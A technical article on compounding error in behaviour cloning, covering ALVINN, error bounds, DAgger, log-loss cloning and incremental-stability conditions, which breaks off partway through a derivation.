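# Compounding Error in Behaviour Cloning, and the Stability Conditions That Bound It

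## Cloned policies and the feedback loop they run in

Behaviour cloning makes a controller from recorded behaviour. An expert, usually a person, performs a task while a computer logs the sensor readings and the expert's actions. A supervised learning algorithm then uses the log to fit a function that predicts the expert's action from the sensor readings at the same moment. This function is a policy, meaning a rule that maps what a system observes to the action it takes. A policy learned this way is called a clone. Engineers have used behaviour cloning for cars, helicopters and robot arms, partly because it needs neither a formula for good performance nor trial and error on the machine.

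Supervised learning assumes that test inputs come from the same distribution as training inputs. This is not guaranteed for a running policy, because its actions help determine its next inputs. If a cloned driving policy turns the wheel slightly too far, the next camera image comes from a slightly different place on the road, and the policy must then act on that image.

### ALVINN and the missing recoveries

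The classic case is ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), a small neural network that Dean Pomerleau built at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s to steer the Navlab, a modified Chevrolet van. Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a version in which a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels fed five hidden units, which fed thirty output units for steering directions from sharp left to sharp right.

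The state is everything that affects what happens next, here the van's position and heading relative to the road, its speed, and the shape of the road ahead. The observation is the part of the state that reaches the policy, here 960 pixel values. The action is the steering direction. The dynamics are the rule that gives the next state from the current state and action, here the mechanics of a van on a road. The horizon, T, is the number of steps for which the policy runs. ALVINN could process 25 images a second, so a minute of driving at that rate has a horizon of 1,500 steps. Theorists usually let the policy read the state directly, which removes one source of error, but the policy's actions still affect the states it sees next.

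Pomerleau (1989) trained the first version of ALVINN on 1,200 computer-generated road scenes rather than human driving. Each scene was labelled with the steering direction that would bring the van to the road centre a short distance ahead. The generator varied the van's position, so some scenes showed the road from off-centre. But generating the scenes took about six hours of computer time, and a network trained on gentle synthetic curves performed poorly on sharp real ones. Pomerleau therefore put a person at the wheel and trained the network during the drive, with the current camera image as input and the person's current steering direction as the target.

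This created a difficulty that Pomerleau had foreseen in 1989. A competent driver stays near the middle of the road, so the log contains few or no examples of a van that has strayed and is coming back. In *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance*, Pomerleau (1992) considered asking the driver to swerve on purpose, but rejected the idea because swerving in traffic is dangerous and someone would have to switch the learning off during each swerve away from the centre to keep the network from also learning to swerve off the road.

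What he did instead was to manufacture the missing views. Software shifted and rotated each camera image 14 times, so that the van appeared to stand to one side of its true position or to point in a slightly wrong direction. The shifts went up to 1.25 metres either way in Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* and up to 0.6 metres in the thesis of 1992, with rotations of up to six degrees in both. Each new image also needed a new steering label, which he computed from a simple model of driving: steer along the arc that leads back to the point for which the person was heading. If that point lies a distance l ahead and a distance y to the side, the radius of the arc is

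r = (l² + y²) / (2y).

For a van half a metre off its line and a target 20 metres ahead, r is about 400 metres, a gentle curve back.

Manufacturing an image by shifting a recorded one leaves a strip at the edge that the camera never captured. Pomerleau's first method of filling this strip smeared the lane markings sideways. The length of the smear correlated with the correct steering direction, so the network came to depend on it and drove poorly on real roads, where there are no smears. A more realistic way of filling the strip cut the steering error on 100 fresh images by 37 per cent.

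In a road test, three networks each drove 100 metres of a paved bicycle path after training on another stretch that ended in a long right turn. The first network, trained only on the raw camera images, soon left the path on the right. The second, trained with the shifted and rotated images as well, followed the whole stretch, averaging 28.9 cm right of centre with a standard deviation of 62.7 cm. The third also trained on a buffer of 200 earlier images, meant to prevent forgetting, and reduced these figures to 2.7 cm and 14.8 cm. Pomerleau attributed the first network's failure to overlearning the right turn. The lack of recovery examples could also explain it, but the transformed images added both variety and recoveries, so the test cannot separate their effects.

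### On-expert error and execution error

There are two quantities here that need separate names. On-expert error is how far the clone's actions differ from the expert's in states that the expert visits:

ε = E[ℓ(π̂(s), π\*(s))], with s drawn from runs of π\*,

where π\* is the expert, π̂ is the clone, and ℓ is some measure of disagreement, such as the squared difference between two steering angles. Training lowers this number, and a held-out part of the log gives an estimate of it. Execution error is how far the clone's states, actions or costs differ from the expert's when the clone itself runs. In terms of cost it is

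J(π̂) − J(π\*),

where J(π) is the expected total cost of T steps with π in control.

A low ε constrains the clone only in states the expert visits. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), which uses a driving simulator, therefore warns that held-out action error does not by itself establish driving competence. Pomerleau had raised a similar objection to his own steering-error figures. He argued that a human driver never makes drastic mistakes, so images from human driving cannot test whether a network recovers from one. To measure how well the network drove, he ran a tube from a bucket of water to the van's rear axle, let it drip as the van moved, and measured the distance from the wet trail to marks at the road centre. Over three runs of 140 metres, the network kept the van within 6.9 cm of the centre on average, compared with 5.7 cm for the human driver.

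In later work on driving, prediction error on recorded drives sometimes failed to show which model drove better. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) compares two models with similar prediction error. One completed most of its trials, while the other crashed in every one, typically because it mistimed a turn or turned the wrong way. A brief error at a turn can cause a crash but barely changes the average error over a long drive. In *ChauffeurNet* (2018), a simpler model predicted the expert's path with fewer errors than the full model, but the full model drove far better when each controlled the car. In *Lao Siji* (2026), a longer round of imitation on logged data gave the best prediction error of its family but added the most at-fault failures when the model drove, although the change in its overall driving score was too small to resolve.

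A clone can perform erratically even when it has ample data and a large enough network. Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* by cloning a neural network that controlled a simulated two-legged walker. The dynamics and the expert were deterministic, the clone's network could represent the expert's policy, and the training set held 1,000 runs of 1,000 steps each. The on-expert loss fell smoothly during training, but the reward the clone earned when it ran varied widely, even between versions of the network one training update apart. These swings persisted when the clone trained on fresh expert runs at every update, so a shortage of data was not the cause. Block and colleagues traced them to the small random variations that training on batches of data leaves in the weights, which the walker's motion then magnified over a long run. Averaging the weights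 over recent updates greatly reduced the swings. A change in the training procedure can therefore sometimes narrow the gap between the two errors without any change in what the expert demonstrates.

On-expert error is still useful. In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) found that plain behaviour cloning did very well on the benchmarks then in common use. They took this as a criticism of the benchmarks, in which the learner can represent the expert exactly and only has to collect enough data. The result is also a reminder that a low ε often goes with good execution, although it does not guarantee it.

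### The same mistake in three loops

Discussions of this failure often mention both covariate shift and compounding error, which are easy to confuse. Covariate shift is the difference between the states seen in training and those the clone reaches. Compounding error is the growth of execution error, relative to on-expert error, as the horizon lengthens.

Spencer and colleagues describe two routes by which a clone's past actions change its inputs. One runs through the dynamics, as when the van drifts and then films the road from a new place. The other is direct, because the designer gives the policy its own previous action as an input. In their example of a car at a yellow light, a driver in the log who braked a moment ago is almost always still braking, so the clone learns to rely on the previous action to predict the current one. If the clone then brakes once by mistake, that action becomes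 part of its next input and makes it more likely to brake again. Either route produces covariate shift. Whether the error also compounds depends on how the loop responds to a deviation, which a calculation with one variable can show.

Let d(t) be the van's distance in metres from the centre of the lane at step t, and suppose that an expert holds the van exactly at d = 0. Without steering, an offset stays as it is; with a sideways correction u, the dynamics are d(t+1) = d(t) + u(t). The clone applies u = −k·d + e, where k is the strength of its response to an offset and e is a constant mistake of one centimetre, 0.01. Putting the two together, and writing g for 1 − k, gives

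d(t+1) = g·d(t) + e, with d(0) = 0.

In the only state that the expert ever visits, d = 0, the clone's action is e whatever the value of k. Clones with quite different responses to an offset therefore have exactly the same on-expert error, and no amount of data from this expert can tell them apart. When they run, each step multiplies the old deviation by g and adds a new mistake, so that

d(t) = e·(1 + g + g² + … + g^(t−1)),

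which equals e·(1 − g^t)/(1 − g) when g is not 1, and e·t when it is.

| Steps | g = 0.9 | g = 1 | g = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 11.6 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1,378 |

At g = 0.9 the deviation levels off at e/(1 − g), which is ten centimetres. This is covariate shift, because the van settles where the expert never was, but a longer run does not push it further out. A cost that sums the deviation over all steps still grows in proportion to T, as it would for any constant offset. At g = 1 old mistakes neither shrink nor grow, so the deviation is their sum. At g = 1.1 the van is more than a metre off by step 26. The entry of 1,378 metres is not a realistic prediction, because a van would have left the road long before then and this simple formula would no longer apply.

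Reducing e through better training helps little in the last column. To keep the deviation at step 100 down to ten centimetres with g = 1.1, the mistake per step would have to shrink from a centimetre to less than a thousandth of a millimetre. Changing g from 1.1 to 0.9 achieves the same with no reduction in e. The example may also understate the deviation, because it holds e fixed, whereas a real clone is likely to make larger mistakes in states it never met in training.

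The middle column, with k = 0, shows a clone that ignores its offset. Control engineers call this acting in open loop, because the actions do not depend on the new state; in closed loop, they do. (Driving researchers also use "open-loop evaluation" to mean scoring a model's predictions on recorded drives without letting it steer.) An error can shrink only if the loop is closed, as with k = 0.1 and g = 0.9, but closing the loop can also make the error grow. With k = −0.1, the clone steers gently away from the centre and g is 1.1. With k = 2.1, it steers towards the centre so sharply that g is −1.1, and the van swings from side to side, further each time.

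*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) describes a simulated system in which a clone's learned feedback was worse than no feedback. The system was stable by itself, which means roughly that the effect of a disturbance fades if nobody intervenes. A clone trained on squared error accumulated large deviations. Applying no control gave larger errors at the start, but these did not build up, and it eventually did better than every learned policy in the comparison. The system was deliberately constructed to be hard, so the result shows that this can happen, but not how often.

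Language models can run in the same loop as vehicles and robots, because the words they generate become part of their next input. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) counts text generation among the applications of imitation learning. This leaves three questions. How fast can execution error grow with the horizon when on-expert error is small? Which properties of the dynamics, the policy or the demonstrations bound that growth? Do those bounds still hold when the policy is a language model, or an agent that uses one to act on software and files?

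## Error growth when actions are discrete

When a policy chooses from a finite set of actions, such as pressing or not pressing the jump button in a video game, its choice either matches the expert's or does not. The measure of disagreement ℓ can then be 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. The on-expert error ε becomes the probability, averaged over the steps of a run, that the clone picks a different action from the expert in a state the expert visits. Counting mismatches this way gives a bound on execution error that requires no knowledge of the dynamics.

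### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound that grows with the square of the horizon. Suppose the expert is deterministic and each step costs between 0 and 1. Until its first mistake, the clone acts exactly as the expert would, so it meets only states the expert visits and its training error still applies. If that error is ε at every step, the chance that the first mistake falls on any given step is at most ε, and the chance that the clone has made a mistake by step t is at most tε.

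After the mistake, ε gives no further information. The clone may be in a state that the log never contained, and it may err there at every step, at a cost of up to 1 each time. The expected extra cost at step t is therefore at most tε, and the sum over the run is

J(π̂) − J(π\*) ≤ ε + 2ε + … + Tε = εT(T+1)/2.

An uneven error can do up to about twice as much damage, because an early mistake leaves more steps to pay for. In the extreme case all of it falls on the first step. The error rate there is Tε, each mistake costs up to T, and the product is the general bound:

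J(π̂) ≤ J(π\*) + T²ε.

Adding up chances overstates the danger in long runs, since tε can exceed 1. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the sum for a clone that slips with probability ε at each step and never gets back on track:

Tε + (T−1)ε(1−ε) + … + ε(1−ε)^(T−1).

Each term is the probability that the first mistake happens at a given step, multiplied by the number of steps that then incur extra cost. For ε = 0.001, the expected extra costs are as follows.

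| Horizon | Each mistake costs one step | No mistake is ever repaired | Bound T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

If the clone never recovers from a mistake, a run ten times as long accumulates about 75 times the cost. At T = 1,000 the bound equals the highest cost any policy could incur, so it no longer rules out any outcome. Reducing the bound to 1 at that length would require an error rate of one in a million.

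No general argument can improve on the T² without further assumptions, as a fork in a road shows. The expert turns left at the first step. The right-hand branch is one-way and costs 1 at every step. A clone turns right with probability εT and is otherwise perfect, so its error averaged over T steps is ε. Its expected cost is

(1 − εT)·J(π\*) + T²ε,

which is also the cost in Ross and Bagnell's own example of a tight case.

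A similar effect appears in sequence prediction, where Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen. A program learns to predict the next symbol from the correct previous one, with error rate ε, and then has to continue from its own output. The expected number of wrong symbols is

T/2 − (1 − (1−2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2.

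The same formula applies when there are two possible symbols and each mistake switches the program from right to wrong or back. With ε = 0.001, it gives 4.7 wrong symbols in a sequence of 100 and 284 in a sequence of 1,000. In very long sequences, about half the symbols are wrong, the same as with random guessing.

### Recoverability and DAgger

The quadratic bound charges the clone for every step after its first mistake. Whether a real clone pays that much depends on whether the damage can be repaired and on whether the clone knows how to repair it. Recoverability concerns only the possibility of repair. Let Q\*(s, a) be the expected cost of taking action a in state s and letting the expert act from then until the end of the run. The recoverability constant μ is the smallest number for which

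Q\*(s, a) − Q\*(s, π\*(s)) ≤ μ

at every step, for every action and every state that the clone can reach. In words, μ is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over afterwards.

At the one-way fork, μ is as large as T because even the expert cannot leave the wrong branch. It is small where the expert can return to its usual states within a few steps. Ross and colleagues show that if the influence of the starting state fades exponentially at a rate δ under the expert's control, μ is of order 1/(1 − e^(−δ)). For δ = 0.1, that expression is about 10.5, however long the run. If the cost counts disagreements with the expert, μ is at most 1, because there are no further disagreements once the expert takes over.

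A small μ does not by itself protect a clone from compounding error. Even when the cost counts disagreements with the expert, a clone that errs in every unfamiliar state will, after entering one, keep adding to the cost for the rest of the run. The expert could have recovered, but the log contains no examples of how.

DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), a procedure by Ross and colleagues, obtains the missing examples by letting the clone stray and recording where it goes. Pomerleau had instead manufactured views from positions where the van might stray.

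1. The expert performs the task, and a supervised learning algorithm trains a clone on the log.
2. The clone runs, and the computer records the states it reaches.
3. The expert labels each of these states with the action it would have taken there.
4. The algorithm adds the labelled states to all earlier data, trains a new clone on the whole collection, and returns to step 2.

After N rounds, the designer keeps the clone that performs best in validation. In a variant, the expert chooses some of the actions in early rounds so a poor first clone does not fill the data with irrelevant states.

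The benefit of labelling the clone's own states shows up in a short proof. Let ε now stand for the clone's error in the states that it visits itself. Compare a run controlled entirely by the clone with one in which the expert takes over for the last step, then with one in which it takes over for the last two steps, and so on until the expert controls everything. Neighbouring runs in this series differ in who acts at a single step, with the clone in control before it and the expert after it. The change matters only if the two disagree at that step, and then it costs at most μ. There are T such changes, so

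J(π̂) ≤ J(π\*) + μTε.

With μ = 5, ε = 0.001 and T = 1,000, the bound is 5, whereas the quadratic bound was 1,000. However, the two values of ε are not interchangeable, because imitating the expert in every state a clone reaches may be harder than imitating it along the expert's usual route.

The problem is also circular, because retraining the clone changes the states it visits. Ross and colleagues handle this with the theory of online learning, which *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning* (2023) presents as a game of N rounds. In round n, the learner chooses a policy π_n and then receives a loss function F_n, where F_n(π) is the expected disagreement between π and the expert in the states that π_n visits. An algorithm is no-regret if, over many rounds, its average loss approaches ε_N, the average loss of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. Since F_n(π_n) is the error of π_n in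 its own states, the average of these errors comes close to ε_N, and at least one of the N policies does no worse than the average.

The guaranteed bound is then J(π\*) + μTε_N plus a constant, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to μT. It assumes a strongly convex loss (one that curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount) and unlimited runs in each round. The bound is useful only if ε_N is small, meaning that some single policy must imitate the expert well across all the states that the successive clones visited.

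Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game with a track that floats in space. They trained a linear function to imitate a human's steering from the pixels in a small screen image. Each round added one lap of data, or about 1,000 examples. More demonstrations did not make the plain clone fall off less often, because most of the human's laps were nearly alike. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after fifteen. With an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, which switches at random between policies from different rounds, the kart still fell about twice a lap after twenty rounds.

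In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so its log contained no example of Mario standing right against one. The plain clone often got stuck there, and more demonstrations did not help. DAgger's clones also got stuck in early rounds, but the planner then labelled those states, and later clones learned to get out of them. The later clones covered about 3,000 of a possible 4,200 to 4,300 units of distance per stage.

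DAgger's gain was smaller in a handwriting test, in which a program read words letter by letter and used its previous guess as an input. Reading each letter separately gave 82 per cent accuracy. Training with the correct previous letter as an extra input raised this to 83.6 per cent, and DAgger raised it to 85.5. A wrong guess changed only a small part of the next input, because the image of the next letter stayed the same, so DAgger had less error to remove.

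### From single actions to whole runs

These results encouraged the view that avoiding quadratic growth requires an expert who answers questions during training. Foster, Block and Misra challenged this view by analysing demonstrations as whole runs rather than as separate steps.

The simplest case has a deterministic expert and a finite set Π of deterministic policies, one of which is the expert's. Consider a policy that disagrees with the expert somewhere in a run with probability p. The chance that n independent demonstrations all fail to expose a disagreement is (1−p)^n, which is at most e^(−pn). With |Π| candidates, the chance that any policy this bad still fits all the data is at most |Π|·e^(−pn). Setting that chance to a small number δ and solving for p shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy that fits the demonstrations perfectly satisfies

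p ≤ log(|Π|/δ) / n.

If R is the highest total cost a run can have, the execution error is at most R·p. With a million candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.01, p is at most 1.8 per cent, whether a run lasts a hundred steps or ten thousand.

The horizon T does not appear because the calculation never uses a per-step error. The quadratic argument starts with the per-step error ε and multiplies it by T to allow for mistakes spread thinly over the run. Each demonstration is a run of T steps, so a policy that rarely errs at any one step but often errs over a whole run would disagree with many of the demonstrations, and training would reject it.

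Neural networks usually give probabilities for the possible actions, so a perfect fit is the wrong criterion for them. Foster and colleagues use log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the expert's action. The probability of a whole run under a policy π is the product of the probabilities of the starting state, the transitions, and the actions, π(a|s). The first two depend on the environment and are the same for every candidate policy. Minimising the log loss summed over all steps therefore selects the policy that makes the whole recorded runs most probable.

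To measure how far the clone's runs then differ from the expert's, let P(τ) and P\*(τ) be the probabilities of a run τ under the clone and the expert. The squared Hellinger distance between the two distributions is

D² = Σ (√P(τ) − √P\*(τ))², summed over all possible runs.

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they have no run in common. A standard result on choosing the most probable model gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

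D² ≤ 2·log(|Π|/δ) / n.

For a deterministic expert, the probability that the clone departs from the expert's actions during a run is at most D². Let w be the probability that the clone reproduces all the expert's actions along a given expert run. The probability of a departure is the average of 1 − w over the expert's runs, while D² is twice the average of 1 − √w. Since 1 − w equals (1 − √w)(1 + √w), it is at most 2(1 − √w). The execution error is therefore at most R·D², which is at most 2R·log(|Π|/δ)/n. Foster and colleagues proved this bound, up to constants. If the expert is stochastic, the guarantee can weaken to order R·√(log|Π|/n), but it still does not contain T.

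The result holds under three conditions. The expert's policy must be in the set the learner chooses from. The total cost R must stay bounded as runs lengthen, as it does when only success or failure at the end counts. The policy must also share its parameters across steps, as ALVINN did by applying the same network to every image. A learner that fits a separate rule for each step has far more candidate policies, which makes log|Π| T times its value for a single step, so the bound depends on the horizon again.

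The table compares the guarantees for a deterministic expert, leaving out constants. L is the logarithm of the number of candidate policies or, if each step has separate parameters, of the number of candidate rules for one step. The guarantee in the interactive row holds if the learner's error in the states it visits falls as L/n.

| Method | Extra cost | If a run can cost up to T | If a run can cost at most 1 |
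|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, per-step argument | RTL/n | T²L/n | TL/n |
| Interactive learning | μTL/n | μTL/n | μTL/n, with μ ≤ 1 |
| Cloning with log loss, shared parameters | RL/n | TL/n | L/n |
| Cloning with log loss, separate parameters | RTL/n | T²L/n | TL/n |

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by cloning trained policies for Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, and for the Atari game BeamRider, varying the number of demonstrations and the horizon. Because Walker2d gives a reward at every step, the prediction there concerns the share of the available reward that the clone loses, not the total. For a given number of demonstrations, the clones' shortfall did not grow with the horizon in either task. This supports the theory, but the conditions were favourable because the experts were neural networks, which a similar network can plausibly represent. Longer demonstrations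 also contain more labelled steps, so clones trained at longer horizons had more data for the same number of demonstrations.

BeamRider has a small set of actions, whereas Walker2d takes continuous joint torques. Log loss can apply to continuous actions if the policy assigns them a probability density. A deterministic clone with continuous actions almost never reproduces the expert's action exactly, so p is close to 1 and the argument guarantees nothing. The erratic walker of Block and colleagues imitated a deterministic expert with continuous actions.

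### When the expert still has to answer questions

With costs of up to 1 per step and shared parameters, the error bound for log-loss cloning grows linearly with T, as does DAgger's when μ is constant. The quadratic bound is therefore no longer a sufficient reason to insist on interaction. Foster and colleagues also showed that, without further assumptions about the set of policies, interaction cannot improve on log-loss cloning in general, even in mild environments.

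A case with two states shows why. Each run starts in state A with probability 1 − 1/n or in state B with probability 1/n, and stays there. The learner knows what the expert does in A, but in B two actions are equally likely to be the expert's. Each wrong action costs 1, and recoverability is nearly as good as possible, with μ = 1. After n runs, there is a chance of about 37 per cent that none started in B. Access to an expert during those runs would not help, because the learner would never see B. The learner must then guess, with a one-half chance of being wrong at every step of any run that starts in B. Its expected extra cost is about 0.18·T/n, which matches the log-loss guarantee up to a constant.

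*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* reaches a similar conclusion for policies that are tables with an entry for each state. With a deterministic expert and |S| states, cloning achieves an extra cost of order |S|T²/n, and even methods that query the expert cannot do better in the worst case. The T² matches the last row of the table of guarantees, because a policy that can act differently at each step has about |S|·T separate entries to learn. When mistakes are easy to repair, however, the interactive guarantee for separate parameters is lower by a factor of T/μ.

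A more common reason for interaction is misspecification, where the learner cannot represent the expert's policy. The network may be too small, or the expert may have information that the clone lacks, as the Mario planner did. More data then cannot reduce the error below some minimum. Spencer and colleagues built their three regimes of covariate shift around this distinction and assumed unlimited data to isolate the errors that data cannot remove.

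The easy regime, where the learner can represent the expert, covers the benchmarks on which plain cloning did well. With 25 expert runs per task, the clones scored the maximum of 500 on CartPole, a pole-balancing task, and averaged 3,258 against the expert's 3,554 on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The largest relative gap was on Ant, a four-legged robot, at 3,353 against 4,186, but scores there varied so widely that the difference is hard to interpret. Log-loss theory adds an estimate of how many demonstrations cloning needs to do well in this regime.

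In the hard regime, the policy class is misspecified and the clone reaches states that the expert never visits. Reweighting the log cannot teach the clone to recover from states that are absent from it, and Spencer and colleagues conclude that growth of order T²ε is unavoidable without further access to the expert. Super Tux Kart probably belongs here, since a linear function of a few hundred pixels is unlikely to match a human driver. That would explain why extra laps did not improve the plain clone, and it means that DAgger's success there does not conflict with the log-loss result. Interaction still requires a reasonably small μ, because at a one-way fork, where μ = T, DAgger's bound is also T²ε.

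Between these lies what Spencer and colleagues call the Goldilocks regime. The learner still cannot represent the expert, but the expert visits every state that the clone reaches, if only rarely. Let C be the largest ratio between how often the clone and the expert visit the same state. The bound for plain cloning becomes

J(π̂) ≤ J(π\*) + min(TCμε, T²ε).

With C = 20 and μ = 5, the two terms are equal at T = 100. At T = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, the first term is 100 and the second is 1,000. The first term grows linearly with the horizon, but C can be very large if the expert seldom needs to recover.

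Spencer and colleagues proposed removing C by using a simulator instead of the expert. Their method, ALICE (Aggregate Losses to Imitate Cached Experts), runs the current clone in simulation, estimates how much more often it visits each recorded state than the expert did, and gives the corresponding examples more weight in the next round of training. If the estimated visit ratios are off by γ on average, the extra cost is at most Tμ(ε + γ). ALICE avoids a practical difficulty with DAgger, in which a person must say, moment by moment, what they would do in a vehicle that is not responding to them. However, ALICE needs a simulator accurate enough to show where the clone will go and a log that contains at least a few recoveries.

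## Incremental stability and the bound it gives

Counting mismatches fails for continuous actions because even a tiny error counts as a mismatch. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate this with functions on the interval from 0 to 1 whose slope never exceeds 1. From n exact samples, a learner can predict such a function with an error of about 1/n, yet in the worst case the mismatch rate stays at 100 per cent however large n is. A bound for continuous actions has to use the size of each error and account for how the dynamics amplify or shrink it over time.

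### Growth without stability

The weakest common assumption is that the dynamics and the policies are Lipschitz, which means that their output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in their input. Suppose that, with the expert in control, one step can widen the gap between two states by at most a factor Λ. Suppose also that changing an action moves the next state by at most B times the change. The clone and the expert start in the same state. Let D(t) be the gap between their states at step t, and let e(t) be the difference between the clone's action and the one the expert would take in the clone's current state. Then

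D(t+1) ≤ Λ·D(t) + B·e(t),

and applying this repeatedly gives

D(t) ≤ B·(e(t−1) + Λ·e(t−2) + … + Λ^(t−1)·e(0)).

This is a discrete form of Grönwall's inequality. *On the Sample Complexity of Stability Constrained Imitation Learning* (Tu, Robey and colleagues, 2021) states it as a constant to the power T, multiplied by the clone's summed error. With Λ = 2, B = 1 and an error of 0.01 at each step, the bound allows a gap of more than 10,000 after 20 steps.

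The estimate is often far too pessimistic, because Λ describes the worst single step and ignores any later shrinking. Take a vehicle with an offset d from its line and a heading error h, and suppose that under the expert's control each step gives

new d = 0.5·d + 2·h, new h = 0.5·h.

A heading error of 1 produces an offset of 2 after one step, 2 after two, 1.5 after three and 1 after four. By step 20 the offset is below 0.0001. But a single step can stretch a gap by a factor of 2.12, and the Grönwall factor compounds that stretch at every step, so it exceeds three million by step 20. A better bound must allow for temporary stretching without treating it as repeated at every step.

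### What incremental stability requires

Incremental stability is the property that two runs of a system draw together, so that the effect of a disturbance fades. The version that gives the simplest bound is exponential incremental input-to-state stability. Let s(t) and s′(t) be the states of two runs, with inputs u(t) and u′(t). The system has this property if there are constants C ≥ 1 and ρ between 0 and 1 such that, for all pairs of starting states, all inputs and all t,

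‖s(t) − s′(t)‖ ≤ C·ρ^t·‖s(0) − s′(0)‖ + C·Σ ρ^(t−1−k)·‖u(k) − u′(k)‖,

where the sum runs over the steps k from 0 to t − 1.

The left side is the distance between the two runs at step t. The first term on the right accounts for the difference in starting states, and the sum accounts for differences in inputs. A difference of size 1 in one input can push the next states apart by at most C, and this limit shrinks by the factor ρ at every later step. C is the gain, or largest initial amplification, and ρ is the decay rate. With ρ = 0.9, less than half of the limit remains after seven steps. The lane example with g = 0.9 satisfies the definition with C = 1 and ρ = 0.9. The vehicle with a heading error satisfies it with C = 4 and ρ = 0.81. Its C must exceed 1 because the offset grows before it shrinks.

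Ordinary stability compares a run with a fixed point, such as a pendulum hanging still. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, use the incremental kind because imitation usually means following a whole trajectory. In linear systems the two come to the same thing, since the difference between two runs obeys the same equation as a single run. In nonlinear systems incremental stability demands more. Under the rule

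d(t+1) = 0.9·d(t)·sin²(d(t)),

every run moves at least 10 per cent closer to zero at each step. But two runs that start very close together near d = 10.2 can be almost ten times as far apart one step later, and near d = 1,000 the factor can reach 900. No single C covers every starting point.

The definition also restricts cyclic motion. If neither the dynamics nor the policy depends on time, a run and the same run begun one step later must converge to each other, so the motion has to die out. A steady walk can therefore meet the condition only if an outside clock sets the rhythm for both runs. Zhang and colleagues note that versions with slower decay, or that hold only locally, would also support their results after suitable changes.

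Contraction is a condition on single steps that implies incremental stability. It allows a custom way of measuring distance, a metric, which may vary from place to place. In the vehicle example, let the distance between two states be

√((d − d′)² + 16·(h − h′)²),

which gives the heading four times its usual weight. Every step then reduces the distance to at most 81 per cent of its previous value, even though the ordinary distance may double. This metric never falls below the ordinary distance and never exceeds it by more than a factor of four, which is where C = 4 comes from.

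In general, the metric is a matrix M(s) at each state s, and J(s) is the matrix of derivatives of one step. The system contracts if, for some r below 1,

J(s)ᵀ·M(f(s))·J(s) ≼ r·M(s) at every state s,

where f(s) is the next state and ≼ means that the right side is at least as large in every direction. Each step then shrinks the distance by at least the factor √r, which serves as ρ. Tu and colleagues give the example d(t+1) = log(1 + d(t)²). At d = 1 its slope is exactly 1, so a tiny gap there keeps its ordinary length for one step. Their metric gives more weight to gaps further from zero, and since both runs move towards zero, the measured distance still shrinks.

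A Lyapunov function gives a similar kind of proof. Such a function is non-negative and decreases along every run. The incremental version, V(s, s′), takes a pair of states and lies between two fixed multiples of their distance. If each step satisfies

V(next pair) ≤ ρ·V(current pair) + c·‖u − u′‖

for some constant c, repeated substitution gives the definition of incremental stability. In a contracting system, the distance under the metric can serve as V. The definition itself concerns runs of every length, whereas the Lyapunov condition involves one step at a time, so an engineer can check it state by state without simulating a run. The check must cover every relevant pair of states, however, and someone has to find a suitable V first.

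### The dynamics alone, with the expert and with the clone

"The system is stable" can refer to three different systems in imitation learning. One is the dynamics alone, where the inputs follow a fixed schedule. If these are stable, engineers call the system open-loop stable, because disturbances fade without any correction. The other two are closed loops, with the expert or the clone choosing actions. For a policy π, the closed loop is

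next state = f(s, π(s) + u),

where f now takes a state and an action, and u is a disturbance added to the policy's action.

In the lane example, the dynamics alone are not incrementally stable, because an offset never fades without steering. Demonstrations that never leave d = 0 are consistent with both a stable loop (g = 0.9) and an unstable one (g = 1.1), so a clone can fit them perfectly and still have an unstable loop when the expert's is stable. This can happen even if the dynamics are open-loop stable. For example, if the road is banked so that d(t+1) = 0.9·d(t) + u(t), a clone that adds 0.2·d(t) again produces a factor of 1.1.

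The choice of action determines what belongs to "the dynamics alone". Many robot arms have a fast built-in controller that moves the arm to a commanded position. Zhang and colleagues point out that if the policy's action is that position, the arm and its controller are together open-loop stable. The same arm may not be stable if the policy commands the motors directly.

Stability is a natural assumption for the expert's loop, since a competent expert can usually recover from small disturbances. The clone's loop determines behaviour in use, but it can be examined only after training.

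### The bound, derived twice

Suppose first that the expert's loop is stable with constants C and ρ. Write ŝ(t) for the clone's states and s\*(t) for the expert's, with the same starting state. The clone's action at ŝ(t) equals the expert's action there plus a difference, so

ŝ(t+1) = f(ŝ(t), π\*(ŝ(t)) + [π̂(ŝ(t)) − π\*(ŝ(t))]).

The clone's run is therefore a run of the expert's loop with the bracketed difference as the disturbance. The expert's own run is the same loop with no disturbance. As the starting states are equal, the first term of the definition vanishes, which leaves

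‖ŝ(t) − s\*(t)‖ ≤ C·Σ ρ^(t−1−k)·‖π̂(ŝ(k)) − π\*(ŝ(k))‖.

If none of these differences exceeds e, the sum is at most e·(1 + ρ + ρ² + …), so the deviation is at most

C·e / (1 − ρ)

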